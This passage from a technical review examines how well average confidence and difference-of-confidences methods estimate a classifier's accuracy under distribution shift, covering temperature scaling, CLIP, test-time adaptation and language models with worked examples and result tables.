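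How much this helps depends on the shift. It halved DoC's error, from 25.0 to 12.4 points, on corrupted images from 200 ImageNet classes. On new LIVING-17 subtypes it removed a fifth of the error, and on the cell images it made no difference.

A single temperature cannot correct overconfidence that differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If a network produces the same logits for photographs of a familiar and an unfamiliar animal, scaling gives both the same confidence. A temperature high enough to correct overconfidence on the unfamiliar animals would make the network underconfident on the familiar ones.

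*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) provides a rough measure of how much the best temperature can vary. The study tested how well language models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using ChaosNLI, a set of ambiguous sentence pairs with 100 human judgements each. With a temperature fitted on data with one label per pair, the calibration error on ChaosNLI was still 9 to 24 points. AC's error may have been smaller, because calibration error is only an upper limit on it.

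Fitting the temperature to the human judgements gave values 2.2 to 3.5 times as high. On CIFAR-10 images, where annotators disagree less, the ratio was about 1.3. Dogah attributes the difference to human disagreement, but the two temperatures also minimise different losses, so the ratios do not measure the effect of the data alone.

Guillory and colleagues seem to have found less benefit from scaling in 2021. They list temperature-scaled AC among their ten approaches, but write that only DoC, the direct estimate and the difference of entropy beat plain AC on natural shifts. They give no error for the scaled version in their text or tables. Their networks had much smaller source gaps than those of Garg and colleagues, so scaling had less to correct.

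### Why scaling can leave a source gap

Minimising log loss does not force mean confidence to equal accuracy, even on the data used to choose T. The condition that it does enforce is simplest with two classes. Call the difference between the two logits the lead, and let "hit" be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Setting the derivative of the log loss to zero gives

mean of [ lead × (confidence − hit) ] = 0.

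This would mean that mean confidence equals accuracy if it didn't include the factor "lead", which gives more weight to inputs on which the classifier has a large lead.

Suppose that after scaling, half the source inputs have a lead of 1 and half have a lead of 4, which gives confidences of 73% and 98%. If accuracy is 81% on the first half and 96% on the second, confidence minus accuracy is −8 and +2 points. The sum of these gaps weighted by lead is 1 × (−8) + 4 × 2 = 0, so this temperature minimises the log loss, but mean confidence is still 3 points below accuracy.

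After temperature scaling, the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the source was mostly small in Garg and colleagues' experiments. On ENTITY-30, scaled AC's error was 0.84 points larger than scaled DoC's on familiar subtypes and 0.85 points larger on new ones. Two differences this similar suggest that the network was still overconfident on the source by about 0.8 points, and that both estimates were still too high on nearly every target. The same comparison suggests source gaps of 0.4 to 0.8 points on ENTITY-13, Nonliving-26 and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the gap must have been about 3 points or more.

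The satellite images are a more extreme case, with an error of 12.8 points for scaled AC and 4.5 for scaled DoC. The 12.8 is an average over four training runs, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points. Three runs with an error of 5.9 points and one with 33.7 would produce almost exactly these figures. Since raw AC's error was 33.5 points, scaling most likely failed in one run and worked in the other three. With a ResNet-50 instead of the DenseNet, the errors were 5.0 points for scaled AC and 3.5 for scaled DoC, and they varied little between runs.

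DoC's standard deviation on the same satellite runs was only 0.8 points. If the temperature search fails, the source gap stays large, but DoC subtracts it. This is a good reason to keep using DoC after scaling, even though it usually changes the estimate by less than a point. A user who prefers AC can detect the failure by comparing mean confidence with accuracy on the source data.

The user could also choose T so that mean confidence equals source accuracy. Such a temperature normally exists, because mean confidence falls continuously towards 1/K as T rises. This would not remove the error that the shift adds.

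### When a fitted slope carries over

The fitted DoC estimate tries to correct the added error by learning from other shifts. Whether it succeeds depends on the loss rate, the number of points of accuracy lost per point of confidence. If we ignore the intercept, the error is

error of the fitted estimate = (loss rate on the target − fitted slope) × DoC.

The direct estimate has a slope of 1. On a target with a loss rate of 1.4, a fitted slope of 1.2 halves the direct estimate's error, and a slope of 1.8 gives an error as large as the direct estimate's but in the opposite direction. When the loss rate r is above 1, a fitted slope reduces the error if it is between 1 and 2r − 1.

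Guillory and colleagues fitted lines on three collections of shifts and tested each line on the others. The table gives the MAEs. The last row is a rough loss rate calculated from their averages, assuming the direct estimates were always too high. If some were too low, the true rates are slightly lower.

| Line fitted on | Eleven corruptions | Eight other corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
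|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line (AC) | 9.2 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| No line (direct DoC) | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Eleven corruptions | – | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| Eight other corruptions | 3.2 | – | 6.6 | 43.2 |
| Natural shifts | 7.0 | 9.6 | – | 29.2 |
| Approximate loss rate | 1.22 | 1.15 | 1.44 | 2.21 |

Lines fitted on either group of corruptions improved on the direct estimate in every test. Their slopes were low, so they corrected too little on natural shifts. The eight corruptions had the lowest loss rate, and the line fitted on them helped least on natural shifts and ImageNet-A.

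The line fitted on natural shifts had an error of 9.6 points on the eight corruptions, more than twice the direct estimate's 4.3 and also worse than AC's 7.5. Most of this error comes from the line's slope of 1.44, which was too steep for corruptions. Mean confidence fell by about 28.5 points, so that slope predicts an accuracy drop of about 41 points. The true drop was about 33 points, so the fitted line underestimates accuracy by about 8 points, whereas the direct estimate overestimates it by a smaller amount.

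A steep slope helps on ImageNet-A. Mean confidence fell by about 39 points, so the natural fit, with a slope of 1.44, predicts an accuracy drop of about 56 points. The true drop was 86.5 points, so the estimate should be about 30 points too high, and the measured error was 29.2. The corruption fit's error was larger, at 38.8 points, because its slope was even further below the 2.21 needed to match the true drop.

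Differences in loss rate may not explain all of the error. Each line for natural shifts is fitted to only six datasets, so its slope and intercept are less certain than those of a line fitted to 55 corrupted datasets.

A user without target labels cannot measure the target's loss rate, so they cannot tell which line to use. The choice also depends on which mistake is worse for them. Someone who mainly fears relying on a failing classifier might prefer the steeper natural slope and accept some false alarms on blurred or noisy images.

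### Networks trained on distorted images

Guillory and colleagues found that estimates from a line fitted on corruptions had a much smaller advantage over AC on natural shifts when the network had already trained on distorted images. In the text, they report that the advantage disappeared for one network, which was trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment. In the figure caption, they describe the exception more broadly, as networks trained with AugMix.

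They suggest that a likely cause was comparing the corrupted datasets with ordinary source images instead of distorted ones like those in AugMix training. For networks trained with AugMix, the measured difference in confidence may therefore misrepresent how unfamiliar the corrupted images were.

A related explanation is that the loss rate can differ between kinds of shift. Training on distortions can keep a network's confidence in line with its accuracy on noise and fog but not on sketches. Suppose noise lowers both confidence and accuracy by 8 points, while sketches lower confidence by 20 points and accuracy by 29. The slope fitted on noise is 1, so the fitted estimate equals the direct one and is 9 points too high on sketches. If noise lowered accuracy by less than confidence, the slope would be below 1 and fitting would make the estimate worse.

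The accuracy drops are consistent with this. The network trained with both methods lost about 13 points less than the average network on corruptions, but only about 3 points less on natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues did not test either explanation. One possible test would be to fit the line on distortions unlike those used in training.

### A slope for new subtypes

New subtypes cause some of the largest errors, so they are a demanding test for a fitted slope. Garg and colleagues fitted a line on corrupted and naturally shifted images of the subtypes each network had seen in training, then used it to estimate accuracy on similar shifts of new subtypes. On LIVING-17, the fit reduced DoC's error from 24.4 to 13.3 points. ATC, the threshold method, had an error of 10.2 points without any labelled shifted data.

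The table covers all four BREEDS datasets. Its last two columns come from Garg and colleagues' main comparison, where they tested ATC with two measures of certainty after temperature scaling.

| New subtypes | Direct DoC | Fitted DoC | ATC, same test | ATC with confidence, main test | ATC with entropy, main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVING-17 | 24.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.9 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 18.3 |
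| ENTITY-13 | 22.2 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| ENTITY-30 | 24.7 | 12.3 | 10.2 | 14.3 | 10.6 |

(The LIVING-17 figures come from a plot. The paper's appendix gives 24.3, 13.7 and 10.1.)

The fit removed between 39% and 61% of the direct estimate's error, a larger share than temperature scaling removed from raw DoC's error on the same subtypes. The direct estimate's errors are close to DoC's errors after scaling in the main comparison, so the fit probably started from scaled confidences. If so, the two corrections complement each other.

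Garg and colleagues conclude that ATC without a fit performs about as well as fitted DoC or better. The appendix labels this version of ATC as using confidence, but on three of the four datasets its errors are closer to those of the entropy version in the main comparison, which suggests a labelling mistake. Fitted DoC had a lower error on all four datasets than the confidence version had in the main comparison. ATC's lead in this test may therefore come partly from using entropy.

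Errors of 9 to 18 points remained because familiar and new subtypes follow different lines. Garg and colleagues' plot for LIVING-17 shows a substantial gap between these lines, probably because replacing familiar subtypes with new ones lowers accuracy much more than it lowers confidence, even before any blur or noise is added. A line fitted only on familiar subtypes cannot account for that loss.

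### Fitting on simulated shifts

Users without labelled shifted data can try to simulate a shift by resampling their source data. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) fits DoC this way for binary classifiers. The method draws 100 samples of 250 inputs each from held-out source data, computes mean confidence and accuracy on each sample, and fits the regression to the results. How it draws the samples depends on the expected shift.

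Under label shift, the proportions of the classes change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Moreo simulates this by varying the class proportions from sample to sample. With two classes, a straight line correctly relates accuracy to average confidence, because each class has a fixed accuracy and a fixed mean confidence, so both overall averages change linearly with the class proportions.

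Suppose a review classifier has 95% accuracy and 96% mean confidence on positive reviews, and 75% accuracy and 86% mean confidence on negative ones. The loss rate is (95 − 75) ÷ (96 − 86) = 2, however the mix of positive and negative reviews changes. If half the source reviews are positive, accuracy is 85% and mean confidence is 91%. If only a tenth of the target reviews are positive, mean confidence falls to 87%. DoC is then 4 points and the predicted drop in accuracy is 8 points, which gives the correct target accuracy of 77%.

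The method fails if mean confidence is the same for both classes, because DoC then stays at zero however much the class mix changes. With three or more classes, different changes in the mix can have different loss rates, so one line may not fit them all.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Moreo tests this case with three collections of reviews, from IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp. A language model trained on one collection classifies samples that contain more and more reviews from another. Simulating this shift to fit DoC would require labelled reviews from the second collection, which the user is assumed not to have. Moreo therefore fits DoC's regression on random samples of the source data, without any shifted samples.

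Such a line can still have a meaningful slope. Random samples differ in mean confidence and accuracy only by chance, and samples that happen to contain more difficult inputs tend to be lower on both. With enough samples, the slope approaches

slope = covariance of confidence and correctness ÷ variance of confidence,

where both quantities are taken over individual source inputs. The size of the samples cancels out. For a calibrated classifier the slope is 1, which gives back the direct estimate.

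For a miscalibrated classifier, the fitted line describes how accuracy varies with confidence within the source. In the earlier two-group example, a badly overconfident group grows from a tenth of the data to nine tenths. Accuracy differs by 55 points between the groups and confidence by 25, so the slope is 2.2 if every input within a group has the same confidence. DoC is 20 points, so the predicted drop in accuracy is 44 points, which equals the actual drop.

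This works because accuracy at each confidence level stays the same and only the mix of confidence levels changes. Importance re-weighting relies on the same condition, and it helped little on new subtypes. Random samples of familiar subtypes don't show how often the classifier will be right on unfamiliar ones.

Random sampling also makes the slope imprecise, because mean confidence differs little between samples. If accuracy is 90% and individual confidences have a standard deviation of 15 points, mean confidence varies by only about 1 point between samples of 250. The slope fitted to 100 independent samples would then have a standard error of roughly 0.2. On a target where confidence falls by 20 points, that error alone would make the estimated accuracy uncertain by about 4 points.

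Moreo also proves, for two classes, that a perfect accuracy estimator would make it possible to calibrate the classifier perfectly on the target, and vice versa. The first direction holds because, if an estimator is right for every subset of the target, one can apply it to all the inputs with a given confidence and replace that confidence with the estimated accuracy. A correction that removed the bias from accuracy estimates for every classifier and every subset of inputs would therefore also solve calibration under shift.

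## Do newer kinds of model show the same bias?

Most of the overestimates so far come from convolutional networks trained on one labelled dataset. Newer kinds of model vary in their bias. CLIP and similar models, which match images with text, can be almost calibrated or even underconfident. Networks that adapt to the target can become much more overconfident as they become more accurate. Language models tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones.

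### How temperature sets CLIP's confidence

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, trained on captioned images to give an image and its caption similar representations. To classify a photograph, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the photograph. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes. The similarities are cosines, between −1 and 1, and serve as logits. Dividing them by a temperature τ, as in temperature scaling, and applying the softmax gives the class probabilities.

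Without temperature scaling (τ = 1), these probabilities are nearly equal across classes, so the FRAP method in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* rescales them. CLIP learns a temperature of about 0.01 during training.

Suppose a target has three classes, each photograph's similarities to the three captions are 0.28, 0.25 and 0.22 in some order, and CLIP classifies 70% of the photographs correctly. Whether AC is too low or too high then depends on the temperature.

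| Temperature τ | AC estimate (%) | Error of AC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | −36 |
| 0.05 | 54 | −16 |
| 0.02 | 79 | +9 |
| 0.01 | 95 | +25 |

With many classes, raw similarities make AC useless. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so even if the predicted class had a similarity of 1 and the other 199 had −1, its probability would be only 3.6%. The paper measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 38.4 points for raw CLIP on this dataset. Since no confidence can exceed 3.6%, this error must be underconfidence, and AC would be about 38 points too low.

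The direct DoC estimate would fail differently, by staying close to source accuracy however far accuracy fell. With 200 classes, raw confidence always lies between 0.5% and 3.6%, so DoC can never be more than 3.1 points.

CLIP's similarities are limited to a range of 2, so a softmax over hundreds of classes has to be nearly flat at τ = 1, whatever the training. The paper instead attributes the flat probabilities to CLIP's training, which spreads representations evenly. CLIP's training loss divides the similarities by τ, so the 38-point error shows the effect of leaving out the temperature and is weak evidence about CLIP in normal use.

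### Zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP

In normal use, CLIP's confidence can be close to its accuracy. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy and ECE of one medium-sized CLIP model on ImageNet and four of its natural shifts. AC's error can be no larger than the ECE.

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.7 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.9 | 3.1 |
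| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.8 | 8.3 |

For the twelve networks in the 2021 ImageNet study, AC's average error on ImageNet-A was 47.6 points. The error is smaller for CLIP partly because ImageNet-A was built from images that ResNet-50 networks misclassified, and CLIP makes different mistakes. But AC's error for CLIP is also small on the sketches, which were not filtered this way. It is at most 4.9 points, even though CLIP's accuracy is 20.6 points lower there than on ImageNet.

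CLIP learned from captions, so it has no labelled source dataset in the usual sense. To apply DoC, a user could treat ImageNet as the source. The direct estimate's error is the difference between two confidence gaps, so it would be at most 5.1 points on ImageNet-V2 and 6.8 on the sketches.

Jiang and colleagues also tested ten datasets outside the ImageNet family, where the ECE ranged from about 2 points on food to 8 on textures. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, CLIP was right on 93.3% of images and underconfident at most levels of confidence. The ECE was 5.1 points, so AC would be too low by up to that amount. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar average ECE for zero-shot CLIP, 4.4 points at 74.3% accuracy, over ten datasets with finely divided classes.

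Other CLIP models are less well calibrated. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ordinary ImageNet networks. Calibration depended on which set of captioned images a model was trained on and how large that set was. Models trained on 80 million pairs from LAION, a web-gathered dataset, were clearly worse calibrated than standard ImageNet networks. CLIP's reputation for good calibration came mainly from models trained on WIT, the dataset used for the original CLIP. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) had already found CLIP generally miscalibrated and proposed correcting it with a single parameter.

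Temperature scaling worked unusually well on zero-shot CLIP models. Tu and colleagues chose a temperature using half of ImageNet's validation images and tested calibration on shifted datasets. After scaling, the CLIP models were better calibrated than every other group, and their calibration error fell even on ImageNet-A, where scaling did not help the other networks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* warns that a temperature tuned on source data often fails under shift. For CLIP on datasets related to ImageNet, Tu and colleagues' measurements on 84 models are better evidence than this warning.

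Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled ImageNet images brings back much of the bias seen in older models. In Tu and colleagues' comparison, the 44 fine-tuned models were more accurate than the zero-shot ones but had a higher calibration error on every test set. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2025) reports that fine-tuning mostly causes overconfidence and occasionally causes underconfidence.

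The fine-tuning method also matters. Temperature scaling restored good calibration after WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, but not after FLYP, which keeps CLIP's caption-matching loss during fine-tuning. FLYP left the models overconfident.

All these studies report calibration error, not the errors of AC or DoC on CLIP itself.

### Networks that adapt to the target

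Test-time adaptation tries to make a network more accurate on unlabelled target inputs by changing it while it is in use. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations using averages and variances stored from training. One simple method, BN_Adapt, replaces these with values computed on the target inputs. TENT, a widely used method, does the same and then adjusts these layers' parameters to reduce the entropy of the predictions.

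Lower entropy means higher confidence. With two classes, call the difference between the logits the lead, and let p be the probability of the class that is ahead. The derivative of the entropy is

d(entropy) / d(lead) = −lead × p × (1 − p).

This is negative for any positive lead, so a step that lowers the entropy makes the lead larger. The formula does not use the label, so the step raises confidence in both right and wrong predictions. If confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.9 on inputs that the network classifies correctly 70% of the time, AC goes from matching the accuracy to overestimating it by 20 points.

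Eastwood, Mason and colleagues (2021) measured the effect on corrupted CIFAR-100 images in *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration*. Replacing the batch normalisation statistics gave an accuracy of 56.6% and an ECE of 12.5 points. TENT raised accuracy to 66.0% but roughly doubled the ECE to 25.7 points, which is higher than the unadapted network's 19.4 points.

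Their most extreme result came from pseudo-labelling, in which a network trains on its own predictions as if they were correct. On the hardest shift in a set of handwritten characters, the adapted network was right on 2.7% of inputs, hardly better than guessing among the 47 characters, and had an ECE of 97.2 points. Its mean confidence, which AC uses as the estimate of accuracy, must therefore have been above 94%.

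In 2023, Kim and colleagues measured the errors of AC and the direct DoC estimate on many network designs. Each table cell gives the MAE of AC, then that of DoC. ETA is another method that minimises entropy. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and iWildCam contains wildlife camera photographs.

| Target | No adaptation | BN_Adapt | TENT | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 17.4 / 15.0 | 7.5 / 4.8 | 7.7 / 4.7 | 7.7 / 4.5 |
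| CIFAR-100-C | 18.3 / 12.8 | 11.8 / 4.4 | 14.9 / 5.6 | 16.5 / 4.9 |
| ImageNet-C | 17.3 / 13.7 | 2.9 / 2.6 | 12.7 / 6.5 | 34.4 / 7.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 21.7 / 17.3 | – | 6.9 / 3.4 | 6.9 / 4.4 |
| iWildCam | 23.9 / 2.7 | – | 28.0 / 3.2 | 29.3 / 3.4 |

Adaptation usually made AC more accurate, because the networks became better at the task and so could be overconfident by less. But on ImageNet-C, minimising entropy with TENT more than quadrupled AC's error compared with BN_Adapt, even though it raised accuracy from 31% to 43%. ETA reached the same accuracy as TENT, but AC's error was 34.4 points instead of 12.7. If all these errors were overestimates, AC would have estimated accuracy at about 56% with TENT and 78% with ETA.

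DoC did much better than AC, with a lower error in every cell. Adaptation reduced DoC's error everywhere except on iWildCam, where it was already small. This is probably because Kim and colleagues ran the source data through the adapting networks too. Minimising entropy then inflates confidence on both datasets, and DoC subtracts the inflation measured on the source. For ETA on ImageNet-C, the errors of AC and DoC differ by 26.5 points, so the average gap between confidence and accuracy on the source data must have been at least that large.

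A user who adapts a network but keeps its old source measurements would lose this benefit. Suppose a network has 90% accuracy and 92% mean confidence on the source. Adaptation leaves its source accuracy at 90% but raises its mean source confidence to 99%. On the target, the adapted network has 80% accuracy and 96% mean confidence. With the new source confidence, DoC is 3 points and the direct estimate is 87%. With the old one, DoC is −4 points and the estimate is 94%, twice as far from the true accuracy of 80%.

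Adaptation also weakened the usual advantage of ATC, the threshold method. DoC had the lower error in 7 of the 18 combinations of adaptation method and target that Kim and colleagues tested. On ImageNet-C, for example, ATC's error rose from 4.0 points without adaptation to 10.2 with ETA, while DoC's error with ETA was 7.9.

### CLIP after adaptation

Vision-language models lose much of their good calibration when they are adapted. Jiang and colleagues applied five adaptation methods to zero-shot CLIP. Average accuracy on the four shifted ImageNet datasets rose from 57.2% to between 58.5% and 64.1%, but average ECE rose from 5.0 points to between 10.9 and 28.5.

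They separated the change in confidence from the change in accuracy by looking only at ImageNet-A images whose predicted class stayed the same. These made up 61% to 90% of the dataset, depending on which of four methods they used.

| Method | Images with the same prediction (%) | Rise in mean confidence (points) | Rise in ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDA | 89.9 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| TPT | 82.9 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
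| TPS | 65.9 | 29.7 | 20.3 |
| DPE | 61.2 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

Accuracy on these images cannot have changed, but AC would still rise by the full amount in the third column. With TPS and DPE, ECE rose by about 10 points less than confidence did. This suggests that CLIP was underconfident on these images before adaptation, and that the first part of the rise brought its confidence closer to its accuracy.

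Of these methods, TPT minimises entropy by adjusting the captions for each image, whereas TDA stores information from earlier target images and uses it to refine later predictions. Users therefore cannot assume that a method without entropy in its objective will leave confidence unchanged.

A temperature chosen on source data only partly corrected the calibration error, lowering the average ECE on the shifted ImageNet datasets from 28.5 to 14.1 points for TPS and from 12.1 to 6.7 for TPT. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) argues that earlier fixes for methods like TPT also fall short because they keep minimising entropy.

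Jiang and colleagues instead use CLIP's original prediction for each image as a reference. If adaptation has lowered the entropy, their method raises the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to its original level. This needs no labels, and it lowered the average ECE on the same datasets to between 5.6 and 8.2 points. But it relies on the original uncertainty being about right. On Caltech101, where CLIP was underconfident, adaptation with DPE had reduced the ECE from 5.1 to 1.7 points, and the correction raised it again to 5.4.

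### Language models

Language models fine-tuned as classifiers, such as DistilBERT, show much the same bias as image networks. Large language models that answer questions directly are harder to assess, because their confidence can mean several things.

For a multiple-choice question, one can take the model's probabilities for the answer letters, rescale them to sum to one and use the largest. AC then works as it does for an image classifier. Free-form answers have no fixed set of classes, and the same answer can be worded in several ways. If a model gives probability 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It is Paris", the answer has a total probability of 0.9. Using only the most probable wording of each answer would make AC too low. One can also ask the model how confident it is, but the number it writes need not match the probabilities of its answers.

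*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) applies the idea behind AC to seven multiple-choice capabilities. For each task, it takes the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, which is AC's absolute error. It also estimates accuracy from 1, 4, 16 or 64 labelled questions, and finds that the error of these estimates falls for every model as the number of questions grows. AC's error can be judged against the error expected from simple random sampling. If true accuracy is 70%, an estimate from 64 random questions will be off by about 4.6 points on average, and one from 16 by about 9.

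The direction of the bias depends on how hard the task is. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested eleven models on a range of reasoning tasks and found that confidence exceeded accuracy on average. The models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. If answer probabilities follow the same pattern, mean confidence will vary less between tasks than accuracy does.

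That would make DoC overestimate accuracy by more than AC does. Suppose a model has 95% accuracy and 90% mean confidence on an easy task with labels, and 50% accuracy and 70% mean confidence on a hard task without labels. AC is 20 points too high on the hard task. DoC is also 20 points, so the direct estimate is 95 − 20 = 75%, which is 25 points too high. The extra 5 points come from the model's underconfidence on the easy task. A fitted slope of 2.25 would correct the estimate, but finding that slope requires labels for other hard tasks.

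The same study found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced confidence estimates. That could help separate right answers from wrong ones, but it does not by itself bring mean confidence closer to accuracy. Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow a model's initial training, also change its answer probabilities, so a confidence gap measured on one version may not hold for the next, even on the same questions.

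## How far can the number be relied on in use?

AC and DoC each give the user a single percentage for new data, and the user has no labels to check it against. The published errors come from shifts that researchers chose to test, and a new shift can produce a larger error that cannot be detected from the inputs.

### What the inputs cannot reveal

Garg and colleagues consider a user who knows everything about the source, including how its labels depend on its inputs, and everything about the target's inputs. They state that this user can work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for how target labels depend on target inputs.

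The proof for two classes starts with two labelling rules, A and B, that are both still possible but disagree about how likely illness is for some X-rays. We can build a classifier that answers "healthy" wherever A makes illness more likely than B does, and "ill" wherever A makes it less likely. This classifier is wrong more often under A than under B, but its inputs and outputs are the same under both.

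The same problem can arise with a less contrived classifier. Suppose a classifier labels an X-ray "ill" if it shows a shadow and "healthy" if it does not. On the source it is perfectly calibrated, with 75% confidence on images with a shadow and 87.5% on the rest. It then runs at two hospitals whose images look exactly alike.

| | Source | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a shadow (%) | 60 | 36 | 36 |
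| Mean confidence (%) | 80 | 83 | 83 |
| Patients who are ill (%) | 50 | 35 | 10 |
| Ill among those with a shadow (%) | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| Healthy among those without one (%) | 87.5 | 87.5 | 98.4 |
| Accuracy (%) | 80 | 83 | 72 |

AC and the direct DoC estimate are both 83% at each hospital. They are exact at hospital A but 11 points too high at hospital B, where they indicate a small improvement although accuracy has fallen by 8 points.

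Hospital A is a case of covariate shift, because a shadow indicates illness as often as before and only the share of images with a shadow has changed. Hospital B is a case of label shift, because images of ill and healthy patients look as they did before and only the share of ill patients has changed. Either assumption lets us compute the accuracy by reweighting the source data. In the source data, 45% of all images have a shadow and are classified correctly, and 35% have no shadow and are classified correctly.

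- Under covariate shift, the weights are 36/60 = 0.6 for images with a shadow and 64/40 = 1.6 for the rest, so accuracy is 45 × 0.6 + 35 × 1.6 = 83%.
- Under label shift, the weights are 10/50 = 0.2 for ill patients and 90/50 = 1.8 for healthy ones, so accuracy is 45 × 0.2 + 35 × 1.8 = 72%.

Each calculation is right for one hospital and wrong for the other. The owner cannot tell from the images which one to use and would need outside knowledge, such as the number of patients each hospital diagnoses.

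Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two bell curves. The two error rates are equal if the source classes are equally common and the classifier's boundary lies midway between the curves, so the paper is wrong to say that they differ for every classifier. The mistake comes from a sign error in the proof. The general result still holds, because it requires only one classifier with two possible accuracies.

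Garg and colleagues define covariate shift to also require that every target input could have occurred in the source. Sketches and unfamiliar dog breeds fail this condition if the source has no images like them, and reweighting then has no similar source images to use.

AC and DoC estimate only one average for one classifier, so they do not require full knowledge of the target labels. But whether their estimates are correct depends on the target confidence gap, which the user cannot measure without labels. The theorem does not indicate how large the errors are under real shifts, and measuring them requires tests with labels.

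### More unlabelled data does not remove the bias

The standard error of mean confidence, at most half a point with 10,000 independent target inputs, is still at most 1.6 points with 1,000.

This error shrinks as the sample grows, but the bias does not. If the confidences on the blurred images in the earlier invented example have a standard deviation of 25 points, a 95% interval around AC is about 62% ± 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 62% ± 0.16 points with 100,000. Both intervals exclude the true accuracy of 50%.

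Even a bias of 5 points is larger than the sampling error. With 1,000 inputs, the standard error is at most 1.6 points, so the root-mean-square error is at most √(5² + 1.6²), or about 5.2 points. Unlimited unlabelled data would reduce this only to 5 points.

The direct DoC estimate has additional chance error because the user measures the source confidence gap on a sample too. If source accuracy is 80% and confidence hardly varies, 1,000 labelled source inputs give that gap a standard error of about 1.3 points. More source labels would reduce this error but would not show how the gap changes on the target.

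The formulas assume independent inputs. A thousand video frames from ten clips contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs, so the chance error can be considerably larger than 1.6 points.

### How many labels would do as well?

The alternative is to label a few target inputs and count how many the classifier gets right. If the true accuracy is p and the user labels n randomly chosen inputs, the expected absolute error is approximately

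0.8 × √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The factor 0.8 is about √(2/π), the ratio of the mean absolute error (MAE) to the standard deviation for a bell curve. Setting the full expression equal to a published MAE gives the number of labels needed for an equally accurate estimate, on average. The table lists this number for the errors that Guillory and colleagues measured on natural ImageNet shifts.

| Estimate | MAE (points) | Equivalent labels if accuracy is 50% | Equivalent labels if accuracy is 80% |
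|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 8.7 | 21 | 13 |
| Direct DoC | 7.2 | 31 | 20 |
| Fitted DoC | 5.0 | 64 | 41 |

These label counts are calculated rather than found by experiment, and they assume that the labels are correct, that the user picks the inputs independently and at random from the target, and that the published MAE applies to the user's own classifier and data. The last assumption is the weakest. On video frames, the fitted estimate was off by only about 2.5 points. Matching that error would take roughly 250 labels if the classifier's accuracy were 50%.

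On new subtypes, labelling as few as two randomly chosen examples gives a better estimate on average than direct DoC with raw confidences, which was off by 32 to 37 points on the four BREEDS datasets. Two labelled examples can only give an estimate of 0%, 50% or 100%, but the expected error is at most 30 points whatever the true accuracy.

An accuracy estimate from labels is also unbiased, and its error shrinks as the user adds more labels, although halving the error takes four times as many. But every new target needs its own labels. A company with 200 hospitals would need 12,800 labels to check 64 images at each, and would have to label new images when the scanners changed. It could compute mean confidence at all 200 with almost no effort.

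The user can combine the two sources of information by measuring the confidence gap on the labelled target sample and subtracting it from AC on the whole target. This is the direct DoC calculation with labelled target inputs in place of source inputs, so the bias from the shift disappears.

Subtracting the gap gives a modest gain in precision over counting correct answers. For a calibrated classifier with 70% accuracy and a standard deviation of 20 points in its confidences, 64 labels would give an estimate about as precise as a count from 79 labels. If confidence had no relation to correctness, subtracting the gap would make the estimate noisier than the count.

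### Ranking test sets

Some decisions require only ranking datasets by the classifier's accuracy. Xie and colleagues give the example of choosing which datasets to annotate or retrain on, where it is enough to know where the classifier does worst. Mean confidence is often better for ranking datasets than for estimating the accuracy on each one.

Researchers measure the relation between estimated and actual accuracy with two statistics. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a fitted line accounts for. Spearman's ρ compares the ranking of test sets by estimate with their ranking by accuracy, and is 1 when the two agree completely. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, calculated both statistics for each network over 95 corrupted test sets per collection. Xie and colleagues (2024) did the same for several kinds of shift. The table gives AC's results,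 averaged over the networks in each study.

| Test sets | Study | R² | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, corruptions | Deng and colleagues | 0.911 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | Deng and colleagues | 0.900 | 0.989 |
| 200 bird species (CUB-200), corruptions | Deng and colleagues | 0.677 | 0.885 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | Xie and colleagues | 0.981 | 0.993 |
| ENTITY-30, new subtypes | Xie and colleagues | 0.781 | 0.926 |
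| Office-Home, other visual styles | Xie and colleagues | 0.768 | 0.892 |
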